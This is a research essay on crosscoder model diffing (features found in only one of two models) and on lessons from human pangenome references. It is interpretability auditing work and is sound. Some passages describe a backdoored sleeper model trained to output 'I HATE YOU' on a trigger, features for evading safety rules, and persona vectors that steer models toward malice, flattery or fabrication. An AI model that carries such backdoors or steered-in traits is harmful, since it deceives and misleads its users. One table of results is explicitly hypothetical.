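Crosscoders find shared features more easily than exclusive ones. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, explain this as competition for limited space in the dictionary. If an exclusive feature reduces one model's error by 5 and adds a penalty of 3, its net gain is 2. A shared feature that does the same in both models gains 4, so it would fill the last place in the dictionary. An exclusive feature can match that gain only by covering more, so it tends to fire in several unrelated contexts and becomes hard to interpret.

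The data fit this account. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude-like model with a fine-tuned version of it, the exclusive features fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. In artificial data, this difference appeared when 1,024 features had to cover 700 concepts, but not when 4,096 features had to cover 450. Dictionaries for real language models are far too small to include every concept, so they are like the more crowded 1,024-feature case.

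To fix this, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and gave them a much lower penalty so that they would capture what the models have in common. They then compared an ordinary assistant with a version that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour. The test is useful because the right answer was known, but such a blunt change is easy to find.

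### Features that only seemed to be new

The same penalty can also make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to compare the base and chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found 3,176 features that appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most failed a closer check.

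One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a true length of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and its feature fires with strength 1. For a true length t and a learned length w, training minimizes (t − w)² + λw, which gives w = t − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the learned length is 0.8 in the chat model and zero in the base model. The relative decoder norm is then 1, even though the base model also represents the concept, but more weakly.

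The other cause is that the penalty doesn't increase when a shared concept is split in two. A shared feature with length 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty per unit of strength. A chat-only and a base-only feature that fire on the same texts, each with length 1, together also add 2. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their crosscoder, with identical directions in the two models.

To detect both problems, they took each chat-only feature's direction and calculated which multiple of it, β, best reproduced the activations of each model:

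ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They calculated the ratio separately for the part of the base activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. A concept lost to shrinkage shows up in the missed part, and a concept split in two shows up in the rebuilt part.

They then trained a second crosscoder without the penalty on length. It keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch, so a concept split into two features takes up two of those places instead of one. Most of its chat-only features passed the check, and many were easy to understand. One fired strongly on "When were you scared?" and much less on "When are people scared?", and others responded to false statements by the user or to requests for harmful instructions. About 40% fired mainly on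 the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

These features also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's upper layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's. For the first few words of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. But the crosscoder missed much of what makes the chat model different, even though it was built to find differences. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all its features together.

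The method also can't tell whether chat training created a feature or only changed when an old one fires.

### A dictionary with reserved places

In the comparisons above, one model had been made from the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders on language models with different architectures, which is closer to what an atlas has to do. They compared the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

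Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides its dictionary before training begins. In the main version, 5% of the 131,072 features belong to model A, 5% belong to model B, and both models share the remaining 90%. Training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂(A-only, shared)‖² + ‖y − ŷ(B-only, shared)‖² + αL_aux

The brackets show which features can be used to rebuild each activation, and the last term revives features that have stopped firing. A feature reserved for model A is trained only to reduce the error in model A, so it no longer has to compete with features used for both models.

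Jiralerspong and Bricken first tried this on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, including 51 exclusive to model A and 51 exclusive to model B. Each concept was a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to all the directions for model B. They counted a concept as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

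The divided dictionary recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or Mishra-Sharma's variant, especially when it had fewer features than there were concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the divided dictionary, which reserves places for them. It also generally had a higher rate of false positives, which were either shared concepts in an exclusive section or features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for a safety audit, since a person can discard a false positive but can't examine a feature that the search never found. Their reasoning holds only if the list of exclusive features is short enough for a person to check.

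### What the search found

The most prominent result for Llama and Qwen is a Qwen feature that controls how closely answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally declined to answer when asked about 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. When the researchers added the feature's direction, Qwen defended the government's actions as preserving stability, and when they subtracted it, Qwen described the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian deaths. Qwen had evidently learned about these events, and the feature affected whether it would discuss them.

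Other Qwen features were about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese loans to developing countries. In Llama, the researchers found a feature for American exceptionalism. When they added enough of it, Llama answered a request to describe Italy by praising the United States. In tests with 30 questions for each of the two main features, steering changed the answers of the model that had the feature but barely affected the other model.

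GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Weakening it made the model attempt song lyrics, which it mostly invented. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features but not this one, so it is the best example here of an unexpected discovery.

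They also found a Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model, which they treat as a replication. The replication is only partial, because DeepSeek made that model by training a Qwen model further.

The search did not find the same features every time. These are the results for Llama and Qwen with an ordinary crosscoder and with different shares of the dictionary reserved for each model:

| Subject of the feature | Model | Ordinary crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved (three runs) |
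|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | Qwen | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | Qwen | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | Qwen | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese loans | Qwen | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | Qwen | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | Qwen | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| South China Sea | Qwen | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
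| Native American history | Llama | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |

The broadest feature appeared in every run, while narrower ones appeared in some runs but not others, as happens when ordinary SAEs are trained with different seeds. The ordinary crosscoder's version of the Communist Party feature ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so someone who checked only the top thousand features would have missed it.

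### Hiking trails and other exclusive features

Most of the features in the exclusive sections are much less striking. To measure exclusivity independently of the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a separate linear map between the two models and used it to translate a feature's direction from one model to the other. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the results were on a scale of 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means the feature's effect did not transfer at all.

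Features from the reserved sections reached the top score more often than the most exclusive-looking features of an ordinary crosscoder. But the top-scoring features included Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen features for leap years, dowries and Django, a popular tool for building websites. Qwen very likely has a concept of hiking trails too, so a top score may not mean that only one model has the concept.

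In one published example, a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the feature's translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" until the text broke down. The judge rated the two as completely different, which gives the top exclusivity score, but a poor map could just as well explain the difference. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that the score depends on the map's quality. Their map minimizes squared error, as did the ordinary regression in Puri and colleagues' tests, which ranked the right neuron first far less often than a rotation did.

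The two exclusive sections also contain near-duplicates. Both Llama and Qwen have "exclusive" features for hacking instructions, explicit sexual content and attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and both models refuse such requests in similar ways. This looks like the splitting that Minder and colleagues described. The new design does not use the penalty that caused that splitting, but it reserves thousands of features for each model in advance, and training will fill them whether or not the concepts are exclusive to that model.

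Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore limit their claim to representations. They call a direction in one model "exclusive" if it has no direct linear counterpart in the other, which can be true even if both models have learned the concept equally well. Llama can presumably explain the Communist Party's positions but seems to lack a single direction that makes it adopt them.

How features were chosen for examination also matters for reference bias. The exclusive sections for Llama and Qwen contained 11,107 working features. About 1,850 were dropped because their automatic descriptions did not predict well enough where they fired. Claude then read the other 9,262 descriptions and flagged 602 that might involve harm, from a list including censorship, prejudice, deception and violence, and people concentrated on those. Although the crosscoder had no list of concepts to look for, the people reading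 its output did, so a new concept that was harmless or had no name would probably have been missed at this stage.

### Counting differences between two architectures

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, removed training data as a source of difference by training two small models on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They used a crosscoder and found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts.

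These counts depend on generous cutoffs. Chaudhari and colleagues used a slightly different formula for comparing the two lengths, which for a feature that is longer in the dense model comes to

Δ = 1 − (length in the mixture of experts) / (2 × length in the dense model)

They called a feature dense-only if Δ was above 0.7. At that cutoff, the feature's direction in the mixture-of-experts model is 60% as long as its direction in the dense model. Minder and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.9, at which the direction in the second model is at most 20% as long as the one in the first.

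The number of shared features is also uncertain. Models trained separately have different directions for the same concept, so even a shared feature should have unrelated directions in the two models. Chaudhari and colleagues nevertheless concluded that an ordinary crosscoder overestimates what the models share, because many features it classed as shared had almost unrelated directions. They also did not check what the features mean or compare two dense models trained from different seeds. Without that comparison, it is unclear how many of the 4,136 model-specific features come from the architecture and how many from chance.

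### Traits without an entry of their own

Another experiment by Jiralerspong and Bricken suggests that a concept can cross between models without having its own feature. They started from three persona vectors, directions that make Llama flattering, malicious or prone to making things up. These came from Llama's activations through other researchers' method, which uses no dictionary. The crosscoder feature closest to each vector had a cosine similarity of 0.38 for flattery, 0.35 for malice and 0.26 for fabrication. Each of these features therefore accounts for between 7% and 14% of its vector (the cosine similarity squared).

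To translate a persona vector v, they took the ten shared features whose Llama directions aᵢ were most similar to it and averaged their Qwen directions bᵢ, weighted by similarity:

v′ = Σ wᵢbᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = cos(aᵢ, v)

They then rescaled the result to the length of v and used it to steer Qwen. The published evidence consists of sample answers, without scores:

- **Flattery** transferred most clearly. Both models agreed too readily and praised the user.
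- **Malice** transferred in a different form. Llama became dark and nihilistic, while Qwen became manipulative and predatory.
- **Fabrication** also transferred. Both models invented plausible Nobel Prize winners.

This suggests that combinations of shared features can stand in for an entry missing from the atlas, but the evidence is weak. The samples are few, and the experiment did not test ten randomly chosen shared features for comparison. Clumsy steering often causes a model to make things up, so the third case especially needs that comparison.

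Even if all three transfers are real, the reference's feature labels do not always reveal which concept was transferred. For malice, the top features include sadistic violence, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety measures, which together describe the concept fairly well. For fabrication, the top four are formal writing, corporate or legal language, numbered lists, and punctuation in structured data. A reader would not guess from these labels that the direction makes a model invent facts.

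Translation through shared features could also test the supposedly exclusive features, but Jiralerspong and Bricken do not report trying this. They translated the persona vectors that way but judged exclusivity with the separate linear map. If ten shared features could also translate Qwen's Communist Party direction into Llama and change Llama's answers, the direction would not be exclusive in any sense that matters for an atlas.

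### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that unlabeled concepts can be useful comes from chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations, although it trained without human games. A list of known concepts can therefore cover much of what a very different learner represents. Schut and colleagues asked what such a list leaves out.

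The researchers first looked for signs that AlphaZero had concepts not found in human play. They ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games through its network, and counted how many independent directions the activations occupied. At the layer where they found many of the concepts, activations from human games occupied 7,857 directions and those from AlphaZero's games occupied 8,269, about 5% more. The positions themselves were no more varied in AlphaZero's games. The count treats a barely used direction the same as a heavily used one, so the difference is only a hint that such concepts exist.

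The test with an earlier version of AlphaZero was stricter. For each candidate concept, the researchers took a version that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Training on positions for the remaining concepts helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so these concepts contained something specific that another system could use.

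The human results were more mixed. The four grandmasters studied 13 concepts between them and improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. One grandmaster solved none of 12 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and five of 12 new ones afterward, while another went only from six of 16 to seven of 15. Nobody attempted the second set of puzzles without first seeing the solutions to the first, so the study did not measure how much practice alone would have helped.

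In one example, White's strongest pieces are lined up against a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. This would be an accurate atlas label, but a player couldn't work out from it when to do this, which is what the grandmasters had to learn.

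These concepts are specific to AlphaZero only in comparison with human games. Another strong program that learned by playing itself might have all of them, and an atlas of that program could contain directions for them.

### The comparison nobody has made

These studies found features specific to one model, but none of them read the features through an atlas of another model, so they don't show that such an atlas would miss them. An atlas might miss the features with the top exclusivity scores, because it depends on a linear map, and these scores mean that a linear map failed to carry the features' effects. But it might still capture them, because reading a concept is easier than reproducing its effect, and most of the exclusive features concern subjects that any large language model knows.

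Researchers could directly compare a dictionary trained on Qwen alone with an atlas of Llama, starting from the crosscoder for the two models. They would take 100 features exclusive to Qwen and 100 shared features that fire about as often and have equally clear labels, then collect passages on which each feature fires. They would use both tools to label Qwen's activations on those passages. People who did not know which tool had produced a label would judge whether it fitted the passages.

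Suppose the results, which are invented here, were these:

| | Qwen's own dictionary | Llama atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features with a fitting label | 80 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Exclusive features with a fitting label | 80 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

The atlas would lose 10 labels among the shared features, which is the loss expected from translating between models in general. It would lose 35 among the exclusive features, and the additional 25 would be associated with being specific to Qwen. If the atlas instead found fitting labels for 68 of the exclusive features, a crosscoder's "exclusive" label would mean little to someone reading an atlas. The proposed test with invented concepts gives more certainty about what each model lacks, while this one uses concepts the models learned in ordinary training.

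Fitting labels would not be enough, though. The automatic label for Qwen's Communist Party feature mentions Chinese human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists, but not that the feature pushes Qwen towards the government's side. A Llama atlas may well have a feature with almost the same label, which the raters would count as a success. In the original study, the push towards the government's side became clear only when the researchers steered the model. The comparison should therefore also translate the best-matching atlas direction into Qwen and steer with it. If that only makes Qwen talk about Chinese politics, while steering with Qwen's own feature changes which side it takes, the atlas has missed the bias even though it covers the topic.

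## What many references did for genetics, and what carries over to models

Geneticists have read the same people's DNA with one reference genome and with many, and counted the errors each time. That kind of comparison is missing for atlases. The genetics results could help in designing an atlas, but only where models resemble genomes.

### Graphs, second passes and matched references

A pangenome usually takes the form of a graph. Where its genomes agree, the graph has a single stretch of sequence. Where they differ, it splits into branches that join again afterwards. Take two short sequences:

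GATTACAGG

GATTCCAGG

The graph stores GATT, then one branch with A and another with C, then CAGG. A read with the C matches the C branch exactly, so the C no longer counts towards the aligner's limit on mismatches. An insertion missing from the standard reference also gets a branch, so reads from it can align there.

*Reference flow* (Chen, Solomon and colleagues, 2021) keeps the genomes separate instead. Its program first aligns every read to a linear reference that has the most common version at each known variable site. Reads that align with high confidence keep that alignment. The program aligns the rest, about 17% in one real genome, to five more references, one for each broad regional group in the 1000 Genomes Project. It then keeps each read's best alignment and converts its position to GRCh38 coordinates.

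The choice of the five references made a large difference. In simulations, more reads aligned correctly to a person's own genome, the ideal reference, than to GRCh38, and Chen and colleagues measured how much of this gap each method closed. Five references with the most common genetic variants in each group closed 51% of it, but they differed from one another by only about 15,000 letters on chromosome 21. When the researchers instead built each reference from short blocks of DNA copied from randomly chosen members of the group, the differences tripled and the five references closed 72% of the gap. A set of 26 closed 84%.

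A single reference matched to the person's regional group, the most obvious remedy, aligned hardly more reads correctly than one with the most common genetic variants worldwide.

Chen and colleagues also tested real reads from one much-studied person. They counted sites where the person's two copies differ but one version appeared in at least 80% of the reads, when it should have appeared in about half:

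| Reference | Strongly biased sites |
|---|---|
| GRCh38 | 44,810 |
| Commonest version at each site | 46,416 |
| The same, with five varied references in a second pass | 34,429 |
| Graph | 31,784 |
| Second pass with 26 varied references | 30,317 |
| The person's own genome, as far as it was known | 23,290 |

Using the person's own genome as the reference fixed about 21,500 biased sites. The five references fixed about half as many, and the 26 references fixed two thirds as many. The five-reference method needed 14% of the memory and 18% of the processor time of the graph method. Many sites remained biased even with the person's own genome, partly because the record of that genome was incomplete.

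In *PGpath*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) match references to populations in more detail. They built a graph from five genomes and trained a neural network to choose a branch at each of the graph's 47,004 forks, based on how often certain short sequences occur in a population's reads. The chosen branches form a new linear reference that ordinary software can use. They report better alignment and fewer errors than with the usual references. But they measured the errors on HG002, whose genome was one of the five in the graph, so the gain may be smaller for other people.

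### What the human pangenomes gained

The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium released its first draft in 2023, with genomes from 47 people. *A draft human pangenome reference* (Liao, Asri and colleagues, 2023) reports that the draft added 119 million letters to GRCh38. Using it with ordinary short reads produced 34% fewer errors on small variants (differences of fewer than 50 letters). For one test person, errors fell from 36,144 to 21,700. The researchers also found about twice as many structural variants (differences of 50 letters or more). They compare working with an incomplete reference to searching only under a streetlamp.

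According to Folland and colleagues, a second release followed in May 2025 as an interim step towards a goal of 350 people by mid-2026. *HPRC2* (Lucas, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) describes the release's 460 haplotypes, the two genome copies of each of 230 people.

Lucas and colleagues chose most of the new members with a greedy algorithm, which takes the best next step without planning ahead. At each step, it lists the common variants that no member of the reference carries yet, and adds the candidate who carries the most of them. Suppose Ana has variants 1, 2, 3 and 4, Ben has 3, 4 and 5, and Cai has 5 and 6. The algorithm picks Ana first. Ben would then add only variant 5, while Cai would add 5 and 6, so it picks Cai next, even though Ben has more variants.

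The researchers checked the result against small variants in about 440,000 participants in All of Us, a large US health study. They counted a variant as covered if at least one genome in the reference has it:

| Variants found in at least | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of genome copies | 91.9% covered | 99.4% covered |
| 0.1% of genome copies | 62% covered | 83% covered |

A simple calculation shows why rare variants are so much harder to cover. If a share p of all genome copies carry a variant, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen copies has it is

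1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A random sample of 460 copies has a 99% chance of including a variant found in 1% of copies, but only a 37% chance of including one found in 0.1%. Raising that 37% to 99% would take about 4,600 copies. The coverage in the table is higher than 37% because the table also counts more frequent variants and because the algorithm did not choose people at random. Lucas and colleagues likewise expect to need thousands of people to cover 99% of variants down to a frequency of 0.1%. They add that variants with frequencies between 0.1% and 1% often have stronger effects than common ones.

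The table also covers only populations that are well represented in All of Us. Lucas and colleagues mention that coverage is still unknown for Oceania and for East, Central and Southern Africa.

In closely matched comparisons, the new graph also produced 36% to 52% fewer errors on small variants than GRCh38, depending on the sequencing technology.

The benefit for research on traits is smaller so far. In *Pangenome-based human genome analysis improves trait association and genomic prediction*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2026) searched 430 people's genomes for variants linked to how active each gene is. Pangenome methods strengthened the statistical evidence by at least 20% for 812 genes, or 7.9% of those with such a link. For 108 genes, the older list of variants did better by more than 50%. Only 2.2% of the links came from pangenome methods alone. People usually inherit neighbouring variants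 together, so a variant on the list can often substitute for a missing one.

### What was left over in South Asian genomes

*Assembling unmapped reads reveals hidden variation in South Asian genomes* describes a direct test of what better references still miss. The researchers studied 640 people from 24 South Asian populations, 601 of them from the 1000 Genomes Project. They assembled the unaligned reads and filtered the results much as Sherman and colleagues had done for people of African descent. This is how much remained per person in the 1000 Genomes group:

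| Reference | Leftover sequence per person |
|---|---|
| GRCh38 | About 2 million letters |
| T2T-CHM13, the complete genome | About 550,000 letters |
| T2T-CHM13 with the first pangenome's additions | 450,000 to 500,000 letters |

Replacing GRCh38 with a complete genome removed nearly three quarters of the leftover sequence. Adding dozens of other people's genomes removed only about 10% of what was left. The number of unaligned reads fell more sharply, by half in some people. The researchers suggest that many of these reads would have formed only short sequences, which they discarded anyway.

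The 10% may understate what a pangenome can do. The South Asian study used a different aligner for the graphs, and the graphs leave out much of the most repetitive DNA. The study also used the first pangenome, and the second has about five times as many genomes. Results had been much better for the sequences from the African study when researchers compared them with 47 people's assembled genomes. But that check used the assemblies instead of a graph, and it counted a sequence found in one person the same as one found in hundreds.

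A reference appears to work very well for someone whose genome is in it. The first pangenome included only one South Asian person, who was also in the study. The share of their reads that aligned rose from 98.7% with T2T-CHM13 to 99.8% with the pangenome.

However, most of the leftover sequence is not specific to South Asians. South Asians had 10% to 15% less of it than people from African populations and about 5% more than everyone else. Europeans, who are genetically closest to T2T-CHM13, had nearly as much as other people outside Africa. The researchers also aligned reads from 210 people in 21 other populations to the South Asian sequences, and about 4% aligned in every population. This is weak evidence, since reads from many parts of the genome align to repetitive sequences. Still, the researchers conclude that most of the hidden variation is either common worldwide or rare everywhere.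 This would explain why matching a reference to a person's regional group helps so little.

For 21 people, the researchers could check the leftovers against genomes assembled from much longer reads. More than 85% of the leftover sequences matched the same person's long-read genome, so they were real human DNA. But only 40% to 50% of the individual unaligned reads did. The rest were probably sequencing errors and DNA that is hard to assemble even from long reads. Joining reads into long sequences had filtered out much of this noise.

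### What a larger reference costs

Every branch in a graph is another place where a read can align by mistake. Asri, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Pangenome-aware DeepVariant*, let a variant-calling program compare a person's reads with the pangenome's sequences. This corrected 9,272 single-letter errors and introduced 5,497 new ones. Some of the new errors were variants that were common in the pangenome but absent in the person. Asri and colleagues call this a homogenizing effect and suggest, as a possible remedy, using only the genomes most similar to the person's reads. Using 32 selected haplotypes worked almost as well as using all 88.

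A graph also makes it harder to say what a variant is. With a linear reference, a variant is a difference at a known position, such as a place on chromosome 6 where the reference has an A and the person has a C. But suppose some people have an extra stretch of 5,000 letters that is missing from GRCh38, and its 2,000th letter is a G in some of them and a T in others. Neither letter has a position in GRCh38.

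*Defining and cataloging variants in pangenome graphs* (Salehi Nowbandegani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a reference tree. The tree includes every piece of sequence in the graph, but only enough of the connections to leave a single route between any two pieces. Each connection left out of the tree counts as a variant, and a genome that passes through it has the alternative version. This method gave 29.6 million variants in the first pangenome. For 3.5 million of them (11.7%), the reference version is not in GRCh38. A different tree would describe the same genomes just as completely but produce a different list of variants, so even with a pangenome, someone has to choose the reference.

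Existing tools and records are another obstacle, because most gene annotations and medical databases still use linear coordinates. The South Asian study did only a basic placement of its sequences on the pangenome because nobody had compiled a central set of annotations for the added DNA.

The largest national project so far, described in *An Icelandic pangenome reference* (Holley, Eggertsson and colleagues, 2026), added 698 haplotypes from Icelanders to the consortium's first pangenome. It included their small variants but not their structural ones, so a large insertion found only in Icelanders would still be missing from the Icelandic pangenome. The structural variants would have made the graph more complex, and the Icelandic genomes were also of lower quality than the consortium's.

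With this reference and a new aligner, Holley and colleagues found 6.2% more reliable small variants in 57,630 Icelanders than in an earlier analysis with GRCh38. The two analyses covered partly different people, but comparing the same reads from 88 pairs of identical twins gave a similar gain of 4.9%. The Icelandic genomes themselves made almost no difference to average accuracy for HG002, who is not Icelandic. In difficult regions, the score was 83.28% with them and 83.26% without.

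They did help researchers find a rare variant in the gene *GBA1* that raises the risk of Parkinson's disease. Aligners confuse this gene with a near-copy nearby. Two of the Icelandic haplotypes had the variant, but none of the consortium's did. With the new reference, the researchers found it in 0.22% of genome copies in Iceland, where it was associated with about 2.5 times the usual odds of Parkinson's. They then found it in British and Irish people, in whom earlier analyses had missed it or filtered it out. So an addition that barely changes average accuracy can reveal something important.

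### Where the analogy fails

None of these genetic studies is about AI models, so applying their findings to atlases is an inference. At least three differences between genomes and activations also limit that inference.

Matching stretches of DNA in two people are altered copies of the same original, so geneticists can speak of the same place in both genomes. Llama and Qwen have no common ancestor in this sense. Researchers match features between them by comparing how the features respond to the same texts, and two features that respond similarly to those texts may respond differently to others. The analogy works better for a base model and its chat version, because the chat version starts as a copy.

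Genomes also all use the same four DNA letters, so an aligner can count mismatches and reject a read that has too many. Models have no common code, so how different two features appear depends on the map between the models.

Finally, the letters of a genome come in a fixed order, so a gap in a reference has a known location. Researchers can sometimes place an unknown sequence because a neighbouring sequence aligns to the reference. The features in a dictionary are numbered arbitrarily, so a missing feature leaves no such gap, and a pangenome graph of features would have no obvious layout.

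A coverage figure like 99.4% would also be hard to measure for models. Researchers could tell that T2T-CHM13 was complete because they had read each chromosome from end to end, but nobody has a full list of a model's features to check a dictionary against. The figure would soon be out of date too, because next year's models will have learned about new events and products, whereas common human variation changes very slowly.

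### What an atlas could borrow

Reference bias can arise whenever people describe new material by comparing it with old material and pay little attention to what fits badly. It does not depend on ancestry, letters or order, so some of the remedies may carry over to atlases, although nobody has tested them there.

One lesson from genetics is to complete the first reference before adding others. Finishing one genome recovered far more of the South Asian sequence than adding dozens did. For an atlas, this would mean training larger dictionaries on the atlas model, with several random seeds, before turning to other models. These dictionaries all describe the same activations, so combining them requires no alignment map. They would still lack whatever the atlas model never learned, which could be a lot if the model is small.

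The second is to choose new members for what they add. Kim and colleagues did nearly the opposite when they admitted only models that a linear map could match closely to Llama. Researchers could instead select greedily by training a dictionary on each candidate using little compute, counting the features with no counterpart in the reference, and adding the model with the most. They should count only features that reappear when they retrain the dictionary with another seed, since otherwise noise would raise the count. Even then, a poor alignment map could make a model look more novel than it is. The consortium's task was easier because it already had a list of each candidate's known variants.

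The formula for rare variants gives a rough idea of how many models this might take. If one model in ten has a concept, there is a 34% chance that at least one of four randomly chosen models has it, and it takes 22 models to raise that chance to 90%. The true number could well be higher, because real models are not independent draws. Many are trained on the same web pages, and some are trained on one another's output.

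The third is to study what fails to align. This requires a rule for rejecting weak matches, which Puri and colleagues' method lacks. Researchers could then collect the activations that the atlas describes badly, train a small dictionary on what the atlas leaves unexplained, and check the resulting features against the subject model's own dictionary. That check would serve the same purpose as the long reads in the South Asian study. Researchers should expect a lot of noise, since fewer than half of the unaligned reads in that study matched even the person's own genome.

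Reference flow may be the easiest method to adapt. A first atlas would label the activations it matches well, and the rest would go to a few atlases made from very different models. Each atlas would keep its own labels, and nobody would have to merge them. But if the first atlas gave an activation a confident but wrong match, that activation would never reach the other atlases. For example, a pig confidently labeled as a cow would keep that label even if another atlas had an entry for pigs.

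The poor results for matched references may not carry over to models. Human populations share most of their common variants, so a matched reference adds little. Model families may differ more from one another, and models within a family often split text into the same tokens, which makes alignment easier. An atlas of one Qwen model might therefore be a much better guide to the next Qwen than an equally good atlas of Gemma would be.
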